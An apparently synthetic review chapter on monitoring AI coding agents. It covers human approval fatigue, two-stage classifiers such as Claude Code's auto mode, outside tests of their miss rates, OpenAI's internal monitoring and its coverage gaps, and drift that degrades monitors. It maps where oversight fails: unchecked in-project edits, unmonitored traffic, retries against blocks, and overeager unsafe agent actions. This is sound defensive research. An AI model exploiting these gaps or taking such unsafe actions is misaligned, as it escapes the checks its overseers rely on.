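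Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explain misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and they cited a study that found no effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which both radiologists and airport screeners were susceptible to the effect. Approving a shell command is closer to a task people answer quickly than to reading a scan, so an option to withdraw an approval within a few seconds might help. However, the system would have to hold the command back during that time, and Becker and colleagues list a forced delay before answering among the remedies that failed to eliminate the effect.

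One remedy is to plant targets for people to find. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers, followed by feedback, helped them detect the real targets. When the students had to find two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often that kind appeared among the planted ones. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and assess their screeners.

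A company could do the same with its alarm queue. If it mixed 100 planted harmful sessions into the fleet's 1,079 daily alarms, the harmful share of the queue would rise from 7.4% to 15%. Reviewing the planted sessions would cost $1,000 a day, at $10 each. It would also let the company measure a, which few companies can otherwise know. But Becker and colleagues' results imply that reviewers would improve mainly at finding attacks like the planted ones.

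The monitor helps in the same way, because harm is far more common among the sessions it flags than among all sessions. Systems that ask people to approve every action lose this advantage.

### Approving by habit

Coding agents have commonly asked users for permission before running commands. The program makes these requests whether or not anything looks wrong, so they are not alarms. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

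A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. In Anthropic's comparison, users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval before starting work. This suggests that users read plans more closely, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of judgment.

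Users' settings are stronger evidence that the prompts annoy them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so in those sessions it hardly matters how carefully the user would have read a prompt.

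To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which decides for the user whether to allow an action.

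The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed six that testers stopped.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop fits habituation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main reason testers missed so many dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

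That last possibility is the study's most serious limitation. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and a developer working on a company's live database might well be more careful. Each person also met only one planted command, so the results give little evidence about differences between individuals or about whether people improve after a mistake. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published how many dangerous commands each side stopped but not how many harmless commands each side needlessly blocked in the same sessions. That omission matters because a reviewer can reach any recall by refusing enough commands.

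Still, these objections would have to explain a very large gap between the testers and the classifier. Even if real stakes tripled the testers' success rate, the testers would stop 41% of the commands, less than half the share the classifier stopped.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The stakes in these sessions were real, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

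In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour. He points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on planted instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that the outcome depends less on either a human reviewer or a classifier.

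Having a person review the commands that the classifier let through would have added little in this study. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers stopped six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that were hard for the classifier therefore seem to have been hard for people too.

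If the study's figures held for the fleet, its reviewers would stop only 13.6% of the harm behind true alarms, and reviewing a true alarm would avert $136 on average instead of $900. The break-even precision would then rise from 1.1% to 7.4%, which is almost exactly the fleet's precision. But a ten-minute review of a flagged session should do better than a glance at a prompt in the middle of other work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense if such reviews are rare enough for people to read what they are approving.

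## Two-stage monitors and the error rates of deployed systems

A company can remove many false alarms before anyone reviews them, usually by running two monitors in sequence. The first uses little compute, checks everything and has a low threshold for flagging. The second uses more compute and rechecks only what the first flagged. The system raises an alarm or blocks an action only if both monitors flag it.

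### How the error rates combine

Let r₁ and f₁ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first stage. Of the harmful cases that the first stage flags, the second also flags a share r₂, and of the harmless cases that the first stage flags, the second also flags a share f₂. The combined rates are then

r = r₁ × r₂ and f = f₁ × f₂

Recall (r) and the false-alarm rate (f) both fall, because the second stage can only remove alarms. Precision improves because f falls much further than r. The ratio r/f, which determines precision at a given base rate, is the product of the two stages' ratios, r₁/f₁ and r₂/f₂.

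If a second stage for the fleet of 100,000 sessions upholds 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, true alarms fall from 80 to 72 a day and false alarms from 999 to 100. Precision rises from 7.4% to 42%. The second stage examines only the 1,079 sessions that the first stage flags, so it can use far more resources per session.

The second stage never receives the harmful sessions that the first one misses, so combined recall cannot exceed r₁. Designers therefore make the first stage flag sessions readily. If the fleet's first stage caught 95% of harmful sessions and flagged 10% of harmless ones, the same second stage would leave about 86 true alarms and 999 false ones. That is six more true alarms than the original monitor raised, with no more false ones, but the second stage would have to examine about 10,000 sessions a day.

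A tester has to measure r₂ and f₂ on cases that the first stage flagged. Rates measured on all cases give the right product only if the two stages make independent errors. Take two monitors, A and B, that each flag 5% of harmless sessions. If their errors are independent, they both flag 0.25%. If their verdicts on harmless sessions have a correlation ρ, the joint rate is

f = f_A × f_B + ρ√(f_A(1 − f_A) × f_B(1 − f_B))

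A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the joint rate, to 0.73%. If 1% of harmless sessions look so much like attacks that every stage flags them, adding more stages of the same kind will never bring the false-positive rate below 1%.

Correlation between the two stages is useful on harmful sessions. Two monitors that each have 80% recall will both flag 64% of harmful sessions if their misses are independent, but 80% if they miss the same ones. A good second stage therefore agrees with the first on harmful sessions and clears the harmless ones that the first flagged, which usually takes better evidence or more careful reasoning.

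### Claude Code's auto mode

The classifier in auto mode has two stages. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tools' output. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same prompt with a different final instruction and reasons through the case before deciding.

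Anthropic published error rates for the first stage and for the full system in March 2026.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Dividing the rows shows that the second stage upheld about 5% of the first stage's false blocks and 89% of its correct blocks of overeager actions. This raised the ratio r/f from 11 to about 208.

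If one in 1,000 checked calls is harmful, about 17% of the full system's blocks are correct, compared with 1.1% for the first stage alone. If one in 10,000 is harmful, these shares fall to about 2% and 0.1%. Anthropic has not published the true base rate.

The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 52 cases. Nine misses out of 52 give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. This barely affects precision, which stays between 15% and 19% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but the number of dangerous actions that get through could be nearly twice what the published rate implies. (The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.)

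Anthropic did not explain how it established that the blocked calls in its real traffic were harmless. If one call in 1,000 was harmful, the sample of 10,000 contained about ten harmful ones, and perhaps eight of the roughly 40 blocks were correct. Counting all 40 as errors would then overstate the false-positive rate slightly.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the second stage lets through one more harmful action for about every 780 needless blocks it prevents, so about 0.13% of the calls it releases are harmful. That is just below the break-even precision of 0.15% under the invented costs used earlier for blocking an action, so the second stage would be only just worthwhile. The case for it is much stronger at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, where only 0.013% of the released calls are harmful. A session with 200 checked calls would have 17 needless blocks on average with the first stage alone,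 and fewer than one with both.

### The cost of a false block

At a precision of 2%, auto mode blocks about 48 harmless actions for each harmful one. That precision can be enough because a false block usually causes little disruption. In most cases the agent finds another way to do the task, and according to Anthropic, a false block leads to a single retry.

False blocks do more harm when they repeat. After three consecutive blocks or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If there is no user interface, it ends the process, which could lose a night's work on a job left running overnight. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 checked calls on average. Three in a row would almost never happen if false blocks were independent, but an agent often retries something similar after a block. If each retry after a false block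 had a 50% chance of also being falsely blocked, a quarter of initial false blocks would lead to three in a row.

The limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, but it is imperfect. If the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 43%. The real figure is probably lower for near-identical attempts, since a classifier that blocks one will tend to block the next.

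### Evidence that neither stage has

Rereading the same text cannot correct an error caused by missing information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans a project and rebuilds it. The same command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because their cleaning scripts differ.

They built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a safe twin that pairs the same request and command with a harmless tool. A monitor that reads only the request and the command gets the same input for both twins. However many stages it has, its recall on such pairs therefore equals its false-positive rate, and its precision equals the base rate.

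Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each shell command in an isolated container, then gives a language model a short report of what the command did. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues compared versions of this approver that gave the model different evidence.

| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
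|---|---|---|
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects reduced harm but left the model blocking just as many safe twins, whereas observed effects reduced both.

Auto mode blocked few commands of either kind on these tasks. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% without a monitor. However, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these are not the error rates of Anthropic's product. The tasks also suit Caper because every harm is hidden inside a tool. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced harmful outcomes only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

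Caper cannot undo anything that leaves its container, so the container has no network access. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to Caper. Caper would also lose much of its advantage as the second stage behind a filter that reads only text, because the filter would pass harmful commands that look innocent and Caper would never run them.

### An outside test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact target is not. Its 128 prompts cover four kinds of operations work. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel an old job on a computing cluster where jobs with nearly the same name belong to other people or projects. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe by the researchers' rules.

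Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 87%. It blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, or 19.8%.

| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Delete stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Delete code branches | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restart services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
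| All | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Overall, auto mode was no more likely to block an unsafe action than a safe one. Its precision was 55% when 56% of all actions were unsafe, about what random blocking would achieve. But on the job cancellation task, it was more than four times as likely to block an unsafe action as a safe one.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and several differences between the tests help explain the gap.

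Auto mode does not check edits inside the project folder, and such edits account for 51 of its 115 misses. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when the agent could not find the expected command, it often edited the list directly. Even if the classifier had missed only 17% of the unsafe actions that reached it, these edits would have raised the overall miss rate to 47%. This gap matters for projects that keep live configuration in files, as Ji and colleagues argue, but in many real systems editing a local list would not delete anything from remote storage.

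Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The error rates in both studies depend on how the cases were chosen. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude anything that nobody noticed and probably include too many obvious cases to represent all dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones, so their set contains far more borderline cases than ordinary work does.

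The two tests also define an error differently. Ji and colleagues count an action as safe if its target matches the ticket, owner and environment in the request, even if the user said only that an old job "could use attention". Anthropic tells its classifier not to treat vague remarks as authorisation. A block that follows Anthropic's policy can therefore count as a false positive in Ji and colleagues' test. Their labels also depend on who owns each job, which the agent learns from tool output that the classifier never receives.

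Random labelling mistakes matter much less. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The false-positive rate may be inflated because the agent retried blocked restarts and the researchers counted each attempt separately.

### Later tests of both companies' reviewers

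Anthropic has since given its classifier more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier before and after a round of such changes by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though it warns against treating 7% as the rate on real traffic. Among attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic published no new false-positive rate with these results, so it is unclear whether the new version also blocks more actions needlessly.

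Anthropic commissioned a second evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to stop.

The outside evaluation is more informative about Auto-review, the counterpart in OpenAI's Codex, which cut the success rate of attacks on one OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%, a reduction of about 69%. Trębacz and colleagues had found that Auto-review stopped 99.3% of prompt injections in OpenAI's synthetic tests. The outside evaluation used different attacks, many of them in a browser, and OpenAI has since released a new version. Even so, a gap this wide is a good reason not to assume that recall measured in one test will hold in another.

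### What the number of alerts reveals

Companies publish counts of blocks and alerts more readily than error rates. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox acts as the first stage, and 9,280 actions stayed inside it without review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

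Even if all seven denials were mistakes, the false-positive rate would be about 1% of reviewed actions. The counts put no upper limit on misses, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do harm within the sandbox without Auto-review ever checking it.

The share of sessions with blocks is equally hard to interpret. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but if the false-positive rate were 0.4% and errors were independent, sessions with 26 checked calls each would produce the same 10% with no harmful actions.

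The largest published count comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. The company described the system in March 2026, and IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) gives the main figures. A language model reviewed each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and sent suspicious cases to people. It covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and no real session reached the highest severity.

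A thousand alerts in five months is a light workload of about seven a day, which takes little more than an hour at ten minutes each. If there were 20 million sessions in total, the false-positive rate at this severity was at most 0.005%, even if every alert was false.

But the same 1,000 alerts are compatible with almost any precision and recall, as these invented cases for 20 million sessions illustrate.

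| Harmful sessions | True alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 950 | 95% | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% |

Deliberate tests make the count even harder to interpret. If 600 of 1,000 alerts correctly flagged tests and 40 of the other 400 were real, 64% of all alerts would be correct, but only 10% of those from ordinary work would be.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is some evidence of good recall, but only for behaviour that employees can notice, and the evidence would be weak if there were few reports. With ten reports, for example, the true recall on such cases could still be as low as 74%. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses on real traffic.

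A monitor also misses everything it never receives. In March, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of traffic below 0.1%. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise inside the company, carried out for the research nonprofit METR, that examined this share among other things. METR estimated that monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two figures may not describe the same traffic, because OpenAI's was for coding agents and METR examined the system as it stood on and before July 21. If coverage was 75%, a monitor with 80% recall on the sessions it received would catch 60% of all harmful sessions.

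OpenAI was already expanding the system at the time. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses probes that read the model's internal activity, and the others are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Suppose each layer independently passed on 95% of the harmful cases it received and 10% of the harmless ones. Together they would have a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which gives a precision of 45% even at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The real layers will share some errors, but probably fewer than two readings of the same text would, because the probes use different evidence from the reviewers.

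In August, OpenAI estimated that this kind of monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Under its rules, the most serious alerts page staff directly, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm can therefore halt a legitimate training run if the investigation takes longer than that.

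## Drift: how changes in agents and tools raise error rates

Drift is a change over time in the monitored behaviour, or in what counts as harmful, that makes a trained monitor less accurate. Every error rate so far describes a monitor when it was tested, but the agents it watches keep changing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changes that can alter a product's behaviour without any visible edit to its code, such as a new model version from the provider or updates to the prompts or the documents that the model retrieves. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) adds changes in the software around the agent, such as services moving to new addresses and functions being removed from packages.

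### Three kinds of change

Machine-learning researchers distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. When harm is rare, a change in its base rate is worth treating separately, because it changes precision even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

All three kinds of drift can occur in the fleet of 100,000 daily sessions. The mix of inputs changes if the company gives its agents a browser. Suppose a fifth of the harmless sessions now use it, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of those. The base rate changes if attackers lose interest and harmful sessions fall from 100 a day to 50. The meaning of "harmful" changes if a new policy forbids agents to send customers' text to an outside translation service. Suppose 500 sessions a day do this, and the monitor still flags 1% of them, as it did before the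 ban.

| Change | Alarms a day | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,079 | 1% | 80% | 7.4% |
| New browser | 1,878 | 1.8% | 80% | 4.3% |
| Half as many attacks | 1,040 | 1% | 80% | 3.8% |
| New policy | 1,079 | 1% | 14% | 7.9% |

Only the browser visibly changes the number of alarms. Halving the number of attacks reduces alarms by 39 a day, which is close to ordinary daily variation. The new policy leaves the number of alarms unchanged and slightly raises precision, but the monitor now misses 515 of 600 harmful sessions.

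The remedies differ too. The company can adjust the threshold for browser sessions or train the monitor on them. If attacks have halved, the monitor needs no repair, but its alarms may no longer reach break-even precision. After the policy change, a trained classifier needs new labels, while a language model that judges actions against written rules may need only a new sentence in its instructions.

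### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

When the scores of harmless sessions rise, a fixed threshold gives a higher false-positive rate than its owner chose. Suppose these scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% of harmless sessions exceed it. The next table shows how the false-positive rate changes if every harmless score then rises by the same amount.

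| Rise in harmless scores (standard deviations) | False-positive rate | False alarms a day in the fleet | False-positive rate with a threshold set for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 1,900 | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 3,400 | 0.48% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 9,200 | 1.8% |

A rise of half a standard deviation more than triples the false alarms, even though the old and new distributions still overlap by 80%. The relative increase is larger at the stricter threshold, where a rise of one standard deviation multiplies false alarms by 18, compared with nine at the looser one. Monitors for rare harms most need a low false-positive rate, but the strict thresholds they use to achieve it also make them the most sensitive to drift.

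If drift raises the scores of harmless and harmful sessions by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, because every session keeps its place in the ranking. A company that tracked only AUROC would miss the extra false alarms, though it could eliminate them by raising the threshold by that amount. Drift that reorders the sessions is worse, because changing the threshold cannot correct the ranking.

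### What security researchers found

Much of machine learning assumes a closed world, in which the training data represent everything the system will meet. Abbasi and colleagues cite *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) for the argument that anomaly-based intrusion detection violates this assumption. A real network keeps producing harmless activity that nobody has recorded, and a fixed test dataset contains little of it. Axelsson had the same worry about the DARPA evaluation.

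*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much randomly splitting apps into training and test sets can overstate the accuracy of classifiers that identify Android malware. It used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Earlier evaluations had split apps at random, so a classifier could train on apps newer than those in its test. Malware also comes in families of similar programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set.

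Two classifiers performed much worse when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years than when the apps were split at random. Their F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and from 0.83 to 0.32.

This drop almost disappeared when 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware. The second classifier then scored 0.97 with random splits and 0.96 in time order. Flagging every app would have scored 0.95, so a test set with this much malware could hardly have revealed the drift.

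Testing in time order also changed which classifier scored best. The second classifier had the highest score of the three in the original publications, but over the two test years it had the lowest average F1, at 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the first classifier and 0.64 for a neural network. The first classifier beat the neural network for the first few months, so the better choice between them depends on how soon the owner can retrain. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may not remain consistent over time even with retraining.

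A detector can also decline to decide when an input looks unfamiliar. Transcend, a 2017 system for malware classifiers, and a 2022 successor by Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues do this by comparing a new item with calibration items from the class that the classifier has chosen. If the classifier calls a new session harmless but only four of 1,000 harmless calibration sessions look as unusual, the verdict has little support and the system can reject it. The empty label sets that Li found on unfamiliar network traffic are a similar warning.

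Somebody still has to handle the rejected cases. If the new browser made the monitor reject every session that used it, the company would have about 20,000 undecided sessions a day. Rejection therefore works better as a warning that the monitor needs new data than as a permanent way to run the monitor.

### When agents use unfamiliar tools

Malware researchers mostly treat drift as a matter of time. For agents, Abbasi and colleagues measure something more specific, tool coverage, which is the share of tool calls in a test that go to tools found in the benign training data:

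κ = calls to known tools / all tool calls

To isolate the effect of coverage, they hid the names of a random share of the 103 training tools in their ordinary test sessions and changed nothing else. The next table compares results with every tool known and with none known, at thresholds fixed in training.

| Detector uses | AUROC, all known | AUROC, none known | Harmless sessions flagged, all known | Harmless sessions flagged, none known |
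|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| The same features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| The same features and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

More information about the tools improved the ranking when the tools were familiar but worsened it when they were unfamiliar, and the order of the three detectors reversed. The change came somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. At 48%, the tool counts no longer gave the second detector a measurable advantage over the first. A company could reach that point just by replacing half of its agents' tools, even if attackers did nothing differently.

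The reversal comes mainly from inputs that did not appear in training. The second detector, the logistic regression, receives only zeros as tool counts when a session has no known tools. In tests on entirely new domains, such as medical or banking work, these zeros multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by roughly five to seven, whatever the agent had done. The third detector, a small neural network, has a special code for unknown tools, but no training session contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned what the code meant. It scored unfamiliar harmless sessions much higher than familiar ones.

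The researchers addressed this with a form of dropout. During training, they replaced each tool name with the "unknown" code with a probability of 20%, so the network had to learn to judge sessions with some names missing. With no known tools, its AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and it flagged only 5% to 7% of harmless sessions at every level of coverage. The change did not reduce its performance on familiar tools.

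On five domains held out of training, dropout raised the network's AUROC from 0.64–0.74 to 0.75–0.87, though the network still did worse there than on the domains it was trained on. The detector that ignores tool names did slightly better in each held-out domain, with AUROCs of 0.79–0.90.

The exact crossing point may not apply elsewhere, because the training sessions are synthetic and the five domains share no tools, which is an extreme change. In a similar test on recorded agent runs, the tool counts did not consistently cause the same reversal. Measuring coverage is still an easy precaution, since a company can calculate it from its logs without knowing which sessions are harmful.

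### Thresholds that fail in new domains

A detector can rank sessions well in a new domain and still have the wrong threshold. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested uses a pretrained language encoder to convert the text of each step into numbers, so it handles a new tool's name like any other text and has no untrained input. Its AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in all five new domains.

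But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of the five domains. In the other two, the threshold was too strict, and recall fell from about 80% to 62% and 35%. At a false-positive rate of 10.6%, the fleet's false alarms would rise from 100 a day to about 10,600.

The researchers tried to correct thresholds without labels by taking 200 sessions from the new domain and choosing the threshold that flagged the same share as the monitor had flagged originally. This reduced the logistic regression's average false-positive rate from more than 50% in every domain to between 22% and 31%. But when they assumed that 2% of sessions contained attacks, the neural network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%. The method fixes the number of alarms, so attacks go unflagged if many harmless sessions rank above them. A company can control its reviewers' workload this way, but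 it needs labelled examples to know whether the remaining alarms are useful.

### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

The largest change that Abbasi and colleagues tested was a move to a different benchmark. They trained five detectors on the synthetic AgentDrift sessions and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of agents doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Only 7.5% of the AgentDojo tool calls went to tools in the training data.

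All five performed at about chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. At its training threshold, the logistic regression flagged 22.4% of benign sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so an alarm carried almost no information. The same designs reached AUROCs from 0.74 to nearly 1 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo sessions were possible to classify.

This is partly because each benchmark has its own shortcuts, which do not help on the other. AgentDrift has the text templates described earlier, while nearly every hijacked AgentDojo session contains one of five fixed attack strings. The benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks and definition of a successful attack, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

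AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor that checks actions against the user's goal, did far better, with an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 using an open Llama model and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It had not been trained on either benchmark. It may have transferred because it can still check actions against the user's goal when the tools are new. But Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, so its developers may have adjusted them to suit that benchmark.

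Even this monitor needs local calibration. With the Llama model, taking the threshold from AgentDojo instead of AgentDrift lowered the monitor's false-positive rate by 6.4 percentage points and its recall by 7.5 points. The monitor also relies on the meaning of tool names, and hiding all of them in AgentDrift lowered its AUROC from 0.856 to 0.765. A language model is therefore a good first choice for agents whose tools change often, provided the tools have informative names and the company accepts that most alarms may be false when attacks are rare.

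### Out-of-date references

Naagarajan and Streif tested a milder change on their silent-failure detector, using only the part that reads the agent's internal activations. This part's reference was the average of the activations in known successful runs, in which the agent always chose its most likely next word. They then made the agent's choices more random and generated 150 new runs of airline customer service.

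The AUROC was 0.818 on the original runs and 0.793 on the new ones with the old reference. Recalibrating on successful runs from the changed agent raised it to 0.814. With 41 successes and 109 failures, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance alone could produce the drop. The comparison between the old and new references is somewhat more reliable because it uses the same runs, but the difference is only 0.021.

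The study also provides little evidence about larger changes, because the model, tools and tasks all stayed the same. AUROC also would not reveal a threshold that had become too loose. Naagarajan and Streif warn that a reference stops being valid when the agent changes, and they recommend calibrating separately for each deployment and rechecking periodically.

Another of their results suggests that the detector's inputs can matter more than the age of its reference. When a local open model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated customer, the AUROC of a detector based on the conversation's text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, almost to chance. The AUROC of the detector based on internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. Both detectors had fresh references from successful runs, so recalibration could not have fixed the text detector. There were few successful runs, 21 before the switch and 13 after,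 but the gap between the two detectors after the switch is too large to dismiss easily.

### Noticing that something has changed

A company could recalibrate its monitor on a fixed schedule, but it would rather know when a change has made recalibration urgent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats finding such changes as change-point detection, in which observations follow one distribution until an unknown time and another afterwards. The aim is to detect the switch quickly without too many false alarms.

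The cumulative sum test, a classic method for detecting change, keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. Each day, it takes the number of alarms above the expected count, subtracts an allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to the total. Suppose the fleet expects 1,079 alarms a day, the allowance is 200, and the test signals a change when the total reaches 1,000. If a new tool adds 400 alarms a day, the total grows by about 200 a day and reaches the limit after about five days. The company should then stop relying on the old calibration until it has recalibrated with new data.

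This test would never detect the new translation policy in the earlier example, because that change left the number of alarms the same. The monitor's maintainers have to learn of such a change from the company or by reviewing sessions.

Another approach is to watch the agent's environment for changes. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills (reusable procedures), current systems largely lack such early detection, and attackers could exploit this gap by altering the conditions a skill depends on.

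Drift detectors can also raise false alarms. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, simple checks for changes in the environment had a false-positive rate of 40%, because many changes do not affect what the agent does. A system called SkillGuard instead extracts the conditions that each skill relies on and checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases with no relevant change. In a test on known changes, it caught 76%.

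### How a self-updating monitor works

Once a company knows that its monitor is out of date, it has to find and label examples, retrain the monitor and test it. At Sangfor, this used to take a few days to two weeks per new threat, and the team could handle three or four threats a month. Ming and colleagues describe SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a system that took over most of this work. SESG updates a small language model that screens single chat requests and replies, so it is better evidence about updating monitors than about monitoring agents.

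One round has four steps.

1. **Trigger.** Security staff confirm a failure and supply at least 30 examples. Many failures come from customers' reports, the company's own tests or published research. The system also looks for groups of unusual conversations. It measures each conversation's average distance from its ten nearest training examples, keeps those beyond the 99th percentile of the training data, and passes a group to staff once it contains at least 30 conversations. Staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.
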